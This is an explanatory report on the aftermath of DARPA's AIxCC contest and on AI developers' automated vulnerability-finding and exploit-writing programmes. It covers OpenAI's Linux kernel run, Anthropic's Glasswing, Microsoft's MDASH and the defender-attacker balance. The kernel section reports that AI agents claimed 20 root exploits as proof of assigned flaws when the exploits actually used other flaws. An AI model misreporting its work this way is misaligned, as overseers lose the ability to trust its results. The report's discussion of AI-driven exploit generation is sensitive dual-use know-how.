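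When DARPA's speakers described the contest's achievements in the podcast about the final, none of them mentioned any change in how AI companies test their models. Kathleen Fisher said that the competition had "changed the future of cybersecurity", and the others praised the cost, the speed and the free software. Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, describe the contest and the models' rapid progress as complementary, and don't present one as the cause of the other.

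This silence is only moderately strong evidence against a larger influence. Companies rarely explain publicly why they adopt a test, and people at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI worked with the organisers for two years and may have drawn conclusions from the contest that they never published. An internal document or a former employee's account could still establish such an influence, as could a system card that used the contest's tasks to decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

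## What became of the finalists' systems after the contest?

All seven finalists released their systems as open source within weeks of the awards. The teams later found vulnerabilities in widely used software, but hardly anyone else could run the code as released.

### What DARPA released

Kathleen Fisher said in DARPA's podcast that teams had to publish their code to receive their prize money. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish published theirs on 8 August 2025, the day of the awards. According to AIxCC's slides, All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain had until 10 August and the remaining two teams had until 24 August. All seven systems were public by 22 September.

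AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the semifinal and final versions of each system. It also has the program that computed the scores, a viewer for the planted vulnerabilities, and SHERPA, a tool that writes harnesses.

The contest data took longer to appear. The organisers planned to publish the full tasks, results and system logs in October 2025, provided they had first told maintainers about the real vulnerabilities. On 22 October, curl's lead developer wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the contest's website still gave only partial information about the tasks. It listed one curl task as having "0 vulnerabilities", and he could not tell whether this was an error on the site or a trick question. The organisers had probably included that task only to search for zero-days. He was also still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans of curl.

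DARPA gave Zhang and colleagues full access to the tasks' source code for their study of the contest. In 2026, they wrote that DARPA had not yet officially released the competition data. Until it does, outsiders can't fully check the study's figures.

### Reporting the real vulnerabilities

Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest for DARPA, worked with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) to tell maintainers about the real vulnerabilities that the systems had found in the final. OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics to verify the findings. According to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's account of the process, nobody alerted a maintainer until Ada Logics had confirmed the bug. The organisers wanted to set their reports apart from the poor ones that were already wasting maintainers' time.

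According to Zhang and colleagues, the coordinators contacted each project privately, sent the PoV with advice on how to fix the flaw, and kept the details secret until a fix was released or 90 days had passed. In several cases they also sent a patch that one of the systems had written.

Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, whereas DARPA counted 18 and Zhang and colleagues counted 25. Woeste does not explain the difference. Some of the 27 were not security problems by the projects' own standards. The Java library POI warns its users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so an input that only causes an exception is not a vulnerability in POI. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the bugs, but the affected project had not yet fixed it.

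Some projects had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects their harnesses, and fuzzing with them found the same bugs while Ada Logics was still checking. She suggests that a system should read a project's documentation to learn what the project accepts as a security bug before reporting anything.

It is unclear how many of the vulnerabilities are now fixed. Woeste gives no total, and the six affected projects she names do not include PDFBox or Wireshark, which are both on Zhang and colleagues' list. Zhang and colleagues state that the coordinators had reported every zero-day but that disclosure was still going on in 2026. Ninety days after the awards was November 2025, so some reports probably went out well after the final.

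### The $1.4 million for real software

At the awards, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists who put their technology to work in software that matters to critical infrastructure, which ARPA-H said included hospital systems. Each team could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000.

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that DARPA reviewed each team's proposals to examine important open-source packages and tracked how the team dealt with the maintainers. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000, or 59% of the money available.

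That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which suggests a flat rate, but Cybersecurity Dive also reports a maximum of $10,000 per project. With little more than 30 projects, DARPA could have paid $830,000 only if the limit applied to each team separately and several teams worked on the same projects. The article does not break down the payments by team, but it quotes Carney on some of the finds. He credits Team Atlanta with finding flaws in several core Apache libraries and in U-Boot, a program that starts up embedded devices. He credits 42-b3yond-6ug with finding flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers cripple devices common in critical infrastructure.

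Finding flaws in a package that power companies and hospitals use is easier than persuading them to adopt a new system. CyberScoop had described the prizes as rewards for showing that the technology was in use in critical infrastructure, but there is much less evidence of such use. DARPA introduced the teams to operators and their suppliers, which Theori's Tyler Nighswander said had "varying degrees of success". Some companies did not understand how the systems would work in their environment, some thought their own staff were enough, and some wanted help but could not get permission. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of the companies.

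The best documented success is a project in which Trail of Bits works with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said the project had fixed many vulnerabilities, but he gave no number. Buttercup was of limited use because it was built for source code, and firmware, the software inside a device, usually comes as a binary. Language models read binaries poorly, so Trail of Bits built an entirely new system.

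### Why the released code was hard to run

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half a year after the final, the released systems were still "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. The researchers, many of them from Team Atlanta, had examined the code of all seven systems.

The main obstacle for new users was the software's dependence on cloud infrastructure. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines on Azure and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it called Azure services to add machines as it ran. The organisers had shut down the environment the teams wrote their software for, so a new user had to rebuild something like it before the system would start.

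The systems were also expensive to run. Team Atlanta spent an average of about $1,950 on each of the final's 53 tasks, and Trail of Bits spent about $750. Few volunteer maintainers could pay that much each time they released a new version. Chin and colleagues add that a system with no spending limit can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

Each team had also written its own software for jobs that every system had to do, such as tracking what the models cost and rebuilding a program to test a patch. Someone has to update all seven versions whenever a cloud provider or AI developer changes its interface. The parts of each system were hard to separate, so a researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patching agents would have had to rewrite one team's code inside the other's system.

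Four teams had made their systems easier to run by the time of the study. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain offered standalone versions, and Shellphish published a guide to running Artiphishell locally. Trail of Bits' standalone version of Buttercup runs on a laptop.

### OSS-CRS

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS to run the finalists' systems, or parts of them, on a single machine. It accepts any project in the OSS-Fuzz format. The user writes one configuration file that lists the systems to run and sets the processor cores, memory and model budget for each. Three commands then prepare the systems' tools, compile the project and start the search. The prepared tools can be reused, so the next project needs only the last two commands.

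Every request to a model goes through a proxy, which adds up what each system has spent and blocks further requests when the budget is gone. Each system saves its seeds, PoVs and patches in a folder, and OSS-CRS passes them to the others, leaving out identical files, so the systems never contact each other directly. If one system crashes, the others can keep working with whatever it had already shared.

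OSS-CRS also takes over patch testing. It restores a saved copy of the compiled program, applies the patch and recompiles only what changed before running the usual checks. Chin and colleagues used this to add Claude Code as a patching system in about a day.

Moving Atlantis to OSS-CRS took longer. The researchers needed about one working day for its Java bug finder, three for the one that handles both C and Java, and more than four for the one that handles only C. Outsiders would probably need more time because they would first have to learn how Atlantis works. The researchers left out symbolic execution, which had caused problems on some projects and produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

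They then ran Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, giving each one 16 processor cores for up to 24 hours and a model budget of $50. In March 2026 they reported ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. Maintainers had fixed three, confirmed another and not yet responded about the other six. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented a later version at a workshop that August, and its abstract gives lower figures of seven bugs, one of high severity, in six projects. The abstract doesn't explain the difference, but maintainers may have rejected some of the reports.

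Even seven bugs is a good return on one machine. If the researchers ran each project once, they spent at most $400 on models, or $57 per bug. Atlantis spent about $680 on models for each vulnerability it proved in the final, though the two sets of bugs are too different to compare closely. The researchers had also fitted an ordinary fuzzer into OSS-CRS as a baseline, but they do not report in their results section what it found on the same projects, so it is unclear how many of the seven bugs required Atlantis.

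The larger promise of OSS-CRS is combining the best parts of different systems, but nobody has yet shown how much that helps. Chin and colleagues showed that systems could exchange files, but left measuring the benefit for later. At first they had moved only Atlantis to OSS-CRS. By August 2026 they had added components from every finalist, so the benefit of combining them can now be measured. A project still needs at least one harness before OSS-CRS can test it.

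OpenSSF adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026. Diecks reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (2026) that Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Woeste reports that maintainers have fixed nine of these and confirmed eight more. To help maintainers deal with such findings, OpenSSF offers people to check reports and patches first. Diecks justifies this by citing Team Atlanta's finding that many patches pass every automated test but are still wrong.

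OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain. Its developers claim to have found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Woeste credits 42-b3yond-6ug with 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other programs. Adding these totals could count some vulnerabilities twice. FuzzingBrain and 42-b3yond-6ug both list vulnerabilities in the message broker Mosquitto, for example, and some of the finds may also be among the 83 in DARPA's prize scheme.

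### Where the people and the technology went

Several members of Team Atlanta now work at Microsoft. Taesoo Kim, who led the team, lists both Microsoft and Georgia Tech as his affiliations. HyungSeok Han listed Microsoft in March 2026. By August, Dongkwan Kim and Cen Zhang, lead author of the study of the contest, had changed their listed affiliation from Georgia Tech to Microsoft. Microsoft now has its own system for finding vulnerabilities, MDASH, but these affiliations don't show whether it contains anything from Atlantis.

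Trail of Bits works with OpenAI but has not turned Buttercup into a product. Its research director, Trent Brunson, told Cybersecurity Dive that selling it would "fundamentally" change the company. Theori sells its system as Xint and uses it to examine other companies' products. Theori says Xint has found flaws in the databases Postgres and MariaDB, in Python, and in the kernel Apple uses in macOS and the iPhone. The winning teams told CyberScoop they would put most of their prize money back into research, and a gift from Team Atlanta partly funded Zhang and colleagues' study.

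The teams had to change their systems for this work so that they produced reports a maintainer could read, instead of the raw data a scoring program accepts. The systems also had to handle projects less neatly prepared than the contest's tasks.

Cybersecurity Dive presents the finalists' tools as a much cheaper alternative to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Brunson compares finding vulnerabilities with Claude to eating at an expensive restaurant with no prices on the menu, and says a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 without realising it. But Trail of Bits and Theori stand to gain from this comparison, and their contest systems used models from the same developers. The finalists' code is free, but every request to a commercial model costs money. The savings come from using conventional tools where they are good enough, choosing cheaper models and setting a spending limit. A company could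 do all of this with Claude too.

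## How do AI developers search for vulnerabilities themselves?

By autumn 2026, the four companies that had supported AIxCC (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) were searching real software for vulnerabilities themselves. Their procedures are broadly similar. Models read source code and flag possible flaws, which agents then try to trigger. People check some or all of the results before the software's maintainers receive a report, sometimes with a patch.

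The companies' totals come from different stages of this process. A raw finding is a possible flaw reported by a model, and it may be mistaken or a duplicate. A finding is confirmed once a person verifies it or an input triggers the flaw. Only a small share of findings have so far led to a released fix. Almost all the figures below come from the companies themselves, though outsiders can check a flaw once its details are public, and security firms hired by Anthropic have reviewed part of Anthropic's results.

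### Google's and OpenAI's first tools

Google started first, with the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found in autumn 2024. By August 2025, it had reported 20 vulnerabilities found with Big Sleep. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches. The company said that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers had reviewed each fix before sending it.

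OpenAI launched Aardvark, an agent built on GPT-5, in the same month. Codebase owners choose what it searches by connecting their code to the service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads the whole codebase and writes a threat model, a description of what the project needs to protect. It then checks each new commit against the code and the threat model, and also goes through the project's history. It tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a patch, and a person decides whether to use it.

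Aardvark examined commits, much as AIxCC's delta scans did, but it did not rely on fuzzing, which every AIxCC finalist used. It read code, wrote tests and ran them. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test codebases. That figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a tool that flagged every line would find 100%. Ten of the flaws Aardvark found in open-source projects had received CVE numbers, which identify entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so outsiders can check those more easily.

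In March 2026, OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security. During its first 30 days of testing, it flagged more than 11,000 high-severity and critical flaws, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI says Codex Security found 11,000 high-impact bugs in a month* (2026). By June it had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) adds that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The larger number is weak evidence of how many flaws were fixed because OpenAI doesn't explain how the software decides, and a developer may rewrite code for reasons unrelated to the finding.

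### Patch the Planet

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving defenders its security models and tools. In June 2026 OpenAI added a part for open-source software, Patch the Planet, which it runs with Trail of Bits. More than 30 projects have agreed to take part, including curl, Python and Go.

In each engagement, the maintainers first explain what help they want. Trail of Bits engineers then search the code with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers check every security issue by hand before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They also write and submit patches, and the maintainers decide which to accept. OpenAI reports "hundreds" of issues and "dozens" of merged patches from the initial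 work on 19 projects, but gives no exact totals or cost.

The engineers also used the model to set up conventional tests. With GPT-5.5-Cyber, they built a fuzzing lab covering dozens of entry points in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that this would take at least several weeks by hand. Codex wrote the code that connects each program to a common harness for differential testing, in which engineers feed the same input to several programs that implement the same protocol and look for differences in the results. A third tool searched for flaws similar to those in the CVE catalogue, much as Big Sleep had done in SQLite.

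OpenAI's researchers and partners also searched operating systems and browsers directly. They found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that could give an ordinary user full control, confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, and reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than ten in Safari.

OpenAI's Preparedness team came across a flaw in Firefox while running safety evaluations to measure how dangerous GPT-5.5 was. As a result, Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed the flaw two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working exploits. OpenAI says the fix prompted five of the six registered Firefox entrants to withdraw. If so, other researchers had probably found the same flaw and were keeping it for the contest.

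### OpenAI's search of its own systems

OpenAI also searched its own systems for vulnerabilities, an effort involving more than 250 people and over 100 service areas. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives rates for each stage but no totals. Agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5% of findings on running software, and after this step the false-positive rate was 0.81%.

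Only a small share of the findings were reproduced, but the rest were not necessarily wrong. To reproduce a flaw in an online service, an agent needs a working copy of that service with its databases and settings, and OpenAI found that building these copies delayed the work. Its engineers had to learn to distinguish a flaw that did not reproduce from a test that had not run properly.

Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI later reverted 0.53% of them. That rate is a poor measure of whether the patches were correct, because engineers revert a patch when it visibly breaks something, and an incomplete fix causes no trouble until an attacker notices it.

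### 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the latest Linux kernel, mainly to find local privilege escalations, which are flaws that let an ordinary user gain root access, or complete control of the computer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) summarises OpenAI's research post, and ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* adds the number of targets and the results of an earlier run.

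| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents choose code that ordinary users can reach | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million lines (7% of the kernel) |
| Agents read that code | 2,308 suspected flaws in 12 hours |
| Agents try to trigger each one in a virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced (74.7%) in 30 hours |
| Agents write exploits against a standard Linux system | 1,169 that gain root, 291 that leak information |
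| Exploits for the same flaw count once | 948 distinct vulnerabilities |

The agents attacked a system with its normal protections on, so the 948 exploits are stronger proof than a crash would be. They show that an attacker who already has an account on the machine could take it over.

Even so, when OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful root exploits in an early run, reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root through a different, unknown flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 exploits worked, but they were not proof of the assigned flaws, and patching the assigned flaws would not have stopped them. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

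The model also drafted a patch for each vulnerability. According to OpenAI, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, the model receives the relevant source code and instructions to follow the style of nearby code, run static checks and look for variants of the same mistake. Security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sends anything to the maintainers. By early November, OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious.

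The phrase "found and patched" in TechRadar's headline could therefore mislead. When the analysis ended after ten days, the official kernel contained fixes for 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities. Another 43 had patches in staging, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299. If the three groups don't overlap, the other 545 were still not public. It is unclear how many of the fixes and discussions came from OpenAI's reports, since other researchers were reporting kernel flaws in the same period. TechRadar takes the 61 fixes as a sign that not all the flaws were new.

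The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits at customer prices, or about $1,280 per vulnerability. That excludes the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 privilege escalation exploits by GPT-5.5-Cyber. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The change of model probably accounts for much of this rise, but OpenAI also spent more than twice as much in October as in July, and the accounts of the runs don't show how much the pipeline changed.

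OpenAI valued the 948 October exploits at a hypothetical $18.9 million to $66.3 million by multiplying their number by $20,000 and $70,000, the amounts two exploit contests have paid for a single exploit. No buyer has offered those prices for so many exploits. A test on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's bounty programme for a hardened kernel, is more informative. The pipeline produced 21 privilege escalations for $32,936, or roughly $1,570 each, compared with 26 that kernelCTF had accepted from all researchers in 2026. OpenAI estimated that the 21 would earn about $1.5 million, but kernelCTF had not accepted them at the time.

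Outsiders have confirmed little of this so far. OpenAI showed some exploitation techniques to independent kernel experts, who had not seen them before. OpenAI had identified ten such techniques in a sample of 166 exploits. July's total was also 166, so the techniques may have come from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the newer model. The maintainers' fixes confirm individual flaws, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the full count. Outsiders could not yet repeat the run because the model was unreleased.

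### Anthropic, Firefox and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's early searches were simple. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a talk by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, who used a short script to ask Claude Code to look for vulnerabilities in each of the kernel's source files, one at a time. Each run therefore started in a different place. Carlini said he now had several remotely exploitable memory errors in Linux, a kind of flaw he had never found before.

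Anthropic also worked with Mozilla on Firefox. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Because Mozilla fixed the vulnerabilities itself, its count is better evidence than a developer's count of what its own model found. The comparison between models is less reliable, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

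Project Glasswing, launched with the model, gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. The partners searched and repaired their own code, most of it private, so outsiders can't check the total.

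Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table's May results come from the same post and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that recorded the dashboard's figures at the time. The November figures come from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
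|---|---|---|
| Raw findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the November figures cover every Claude model used in the programme, while Anthropic attributed the May findings to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the entries in the first row as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before anyone had checked them, so that row is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

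Six outside security firms do most of the checking. A firm reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes the report for the maintainer. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This is substantial outside evidence that the flaws the model reports are usually real, although Anthropic hired the firms and publishes their results itself. The rate may not hold for the other 31,590 findings, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look most serious. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

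The model was less reliable about severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62%. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 findings with these ratings and projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The projection assumes that the same share of the unchecked findings is serious.

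The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of them had led to a report by November. Anthropic attributes the backlog to limited capacity, though maintainers already knew about some of the unreported findings. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without being checked by the firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent, after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. Counting CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue, can also mislead because a single finding may have several. For example, one memory error in FreeRDP appears on Anthropic's list under two CVE numbers.

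For open-source software, the maintainers usually have to produce the fix. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which companies use to scan their own code and generate proposed fixes. In the tool's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks this went faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Neither the Glasswing update nor the dashboard gives the cost of the open-source scan.

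At first, outsiders had little to examine. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, searched for CVE entries that credited Anthropic's researchers and found 40, only one of which named Glasswing. In June 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" because Anthropic had reported so many flaws and so few patches without releasing details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck also criticised Anthropic's list of findings for leaving out catalogue numbers and the measures behind its severity ratings.

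Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. It publishes catalogue numbers, severity ratings and technical details for findings whose disclosure period has ended. For findings that are still secret, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full text of the finding. Once the text is published, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether Anthropic has altered the text. The hash doesn't prove that the vulnerability is real, which the firms, the maintainers or someone who reruns the exploit must still confirm.

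### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft's system, MDASH, has the closest connection to AIxCC because former members of Team Atlanta helped build it. Their leader, Taesoo Kim, says in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that AIxCC influenced everything they have done at Microsoft. He also mentions access to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, as a reason for joining.

According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), MDASH works in five stages. It first indexes the code and uses past commits to work out where an attacker could get in. More than 100 specialised agents then search for flaws, each looking for a particular kind. In the third stage, other agents debate every finding, with one arguing as a developer who insists that the behaviour is intended and another as an attacker who sees a use for it. In the fourth, MDASH merges duplicates. In the fifth, where the type of flaw allows,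 it builds an input that triggers the flaw, using tools such as AddressSanitizer.

Kim says that a general model with no speciality finds more than half of the bugs, but that these are relatively shallow. The specialised agents find flaws that the general model would miss. In his experience, a single prompt listing every type of flaw works badly because the model gets distracted.

In May 2026, Microsoft credited MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. One was in the service that manages encryption keys for some virtual private networks. The service copied a record byte for byte, including a pointer to a block of memory, so both records pointed to the same block and the service released it twice. An attacker could trigger this with two network packets, without logging in. The mistake spans six source files, but another part of the same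 code handles a similar copy correctly, and an agent can notice the difference. Microsoft presents the 16 as part of its 12 May release, although it dates the fixes for the two flaws it describes in detail to April.

Microsoft's engineers check the findings and its product teams release the fixes. The 16 entries are public, so outsiders can confirm that Microsoft fixed these flaws, but only Microsoft can say how much MDASH contributed to finding them. The company doesn't give the number of raw findings or the cost.

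Microsoft also tested MDASH on code with known flaws. In a private sample driver, the system found all 21 planted vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms. The driver had never been published, so no model could have been trained on it, but it is a teaching example used in job interviews and presumably much smaller than a typical Windows component. On old versions of two Windows components, MDASH rediscovered 27 of 28 past vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other. These results are harder to trust, because the team had designed the specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. If the test cases were among them, the agents had an advantage they would lack with a new flaw.

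### What remains of the contest's methods

Fuzzing was central to AIxCC, but in Aardvark, MDASH and OpenAI's Linux run, models do most of the searching by reading code. None of the companies has published a test of how many of the same flaws a fuzzer would have found, so it is unclear whether stronger models have replaced fuzzing or find different mistakes. Many entries on Anthropic's list have titles such as "Heap-buffer-overflow", the wording of an AddressSanitizer report. Trail of Bits still considers fuzzing worth a day of an agent's work. Kim also still uses conventional tools to map which functions call each other, because a model would have to read all the code to do the same, which is far more expensive.

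Every system still runs the program to prove a flaw, and for memory errors the sanitizer still provides the clearest evidence. But the developers also look for mistakes that never cause a crash. Mythos Preview found that wolfSSL, an encryption library, would accept forged certificates, which an attacker could use to impersonate a bank's website. Anthropic's list also includes a flaw that let anyone log in to the chat program Rocket.Chat as an administrator. Neither flaw would have scored in AIxCC. To prove such a flaw, an agent has to show that it obtained something it should not have, and a person may have to decide whether the behaviour was intended.

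Removing duplicates has become more important because a search that produces thousands of findings also produces many repeats. MDASH can group findings by the patch that fixes them, much as Atlantis did. Anthropic's corrected totals show that removing duplicates remains difficult even when people review many of the reports.

The developers have published least about whether their patches are correct, even though reviews of patches for AIxCC's vulnerabilities had found many wrong ones that passed every automatic check. OpenAI has people review the Linux patches, but it hasn't published how many they rejected. Kim's group at Microsoft is working on generating complete exploits, partly to check whether a patch stops them. This would be a stricter test than checking whether the original crash still happens, but it wouldn't reveal whether a patch breaks a feature.

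The companies disagree about how much the surrounding software matters. Microsoft argues that the lasting advantage comes from the system rather than any one model. It cites a score of 88.45% on CyberGym with generally available models, about five points above the next entry at the time. A month later, OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber as a single model, about three points below Microsoft's score. CyberGym gives the system a description of each flaw, so it is a weak test of searching a large codebase, where Microsoft's specialised agents should help most. Each company also has a commercial reason for its emphasis, since Microsoft sells a system that can run other companies' models and OpenAI sells models. A better test would run MDASH and a single agent on the same unexamined code with the same model and budget, but neither company has published one.

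## Does finding more vulnerabilities help defenders?

DARPA's case for AIxCC assumes that software contains a limited number of vulnerabilities, so every repair leaves attackers fewer to use. It also assumes that defenders hold the source code and can search it before attackers do, and that automatic repair lets them fix flaws about as quickly as they find them. If all of this is true, better tools for finding vulnerabilities help defenders more than attackers, even though both can use them.

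### Whether the supply runs out

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so fixing some of them may achieve little. Suppose current models can find 100 flaws in a library, and an attacker's search would find a random ten of them. If the maintainers fix 50, the attacker will find five unfixed flaws on average. If they fix 95, the attacker still has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the remaining five.

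On these numbers, defenders get most of the benefit only after fixing nearly every vulnerability, and nobody has shown that a large program has reached that point. Programmers keep adding code, and some patches introduce new mistakes, as several did in AIxCC. Stronger models also find flaws that weaker ones missed, as Mozilla saw in Firefox and OpenAI saw in the Linux kernel.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because attackers and defenders who use similar tools tend to find the same flaws. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same vulnerabilities, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). The withdrawals from Pwn2Own after Mozilla fixed one Firefox flaw also suggest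 this overlap. If the overlap is large, fixing what today's models can find removes most of what an attacker with the same models would find, even if thousands of other flaws remain. The total number of flaws then matters less than whether defenders or attackers get to use each new model first.

Some attacks don't need a flaw in the code. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points to the Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 and the Miasma attack of June 2026, in which malicious packages copied themselves through open-source registries. The attackers targeted maintainers' accounts and the systems that release software, so searching a project's source code for mistakes doesn't stop this kind of attack.

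### Who gets to search first

A company that keeps its source code private has an advantage over attackers, who usually have only the finished program. Open-source maintainers lack this advantage because attackers can read the same code on the same day. Maintainers can still search each change before releasing it, as in AIxCC's delta scans, but this protects only new code. To find vulnerabilities in code already in use before attackers do, defenders must search sooner or use a better model.

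It is uncertain how long a better model stays ahead. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports on tests of 50 models by the security company Forescout. In 2026, all the models completed basic vulnerability research tasks and half wrote working exploits by themselves. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed at the research and 93% had failed to develop an exploit. The two most capable models in 2026 were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Neither needed complex prompts, so an inexperienced attacker could use them.

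Forescout also found four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi networks. One was in code its analysts had already examined by hand. Forescout sells security products, so it benefits when such results worry customers. It conceded that these models might not match Claude Mythos Preview in scale, speed or quality. Still, a developer can't recall a downloadable model once people have copies. If downloadable models trail the leading ones by a year or less, defenders have about that long to act on what the leading models find.

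### Why attack and defence use the same skill

A developer can't easily build a model that finds and repairs vulnerabilities but is useless to an attacker. The clearest example is the proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that lets a maintainer confirm a report and test a patch but also shows an attacker how to reach the flaw. Many attacks on software begin with a crash, although a crash alone doesn't give an attacker control of the computer.

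Patches pose a similar problem because they show attackers which lines were wrong. With open-source software, the fix often appears in a public repository before most users can install a new version. An attacker who starts from a patch doesn't have to search the whole codebase, so the task is closer to a delta scan than a full scan.

Models have made it fast and cheap to turn disclosed flaws into working exploits. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview did this for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. These figures come from the model's developer, and few people could use the model at the time. Still, the results suggest that waiting a week to install an update is riskier than it used to be.

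A disclosed flaw doesn't always lead to successful attacks so quickly. In October 2026 CISA told organisations to immediately patch two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Five days later it gave federal agencies three days, until 29 October, to do so. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* cites an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike. By then CrowdStrike had seen probing and failed attempts but no successful attack. Code demonstrating the flaws was public, but an attacker had to adapt it to each target's version of PHP, application and supporting software. CrowdStrike thought an exploit that worked everywhere was unlikely.

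In the same episode, agencies still had a lot of work to do once a patch existed. Many applications include PHP, so an agency had to find every copy, follow up with contractors and hosting companies, and confirm that the update had reached the machines in use. It also had to check whether someone had already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

### The load on maintainers

The third assumption, that repair keeps pace with discovery, has so far been false for much open-source software. Maintainers had patched 12% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them by November 2026. Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, said that fewer than 5% of thousands of confirmed open-source flaws from the months before June had been patched, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*.

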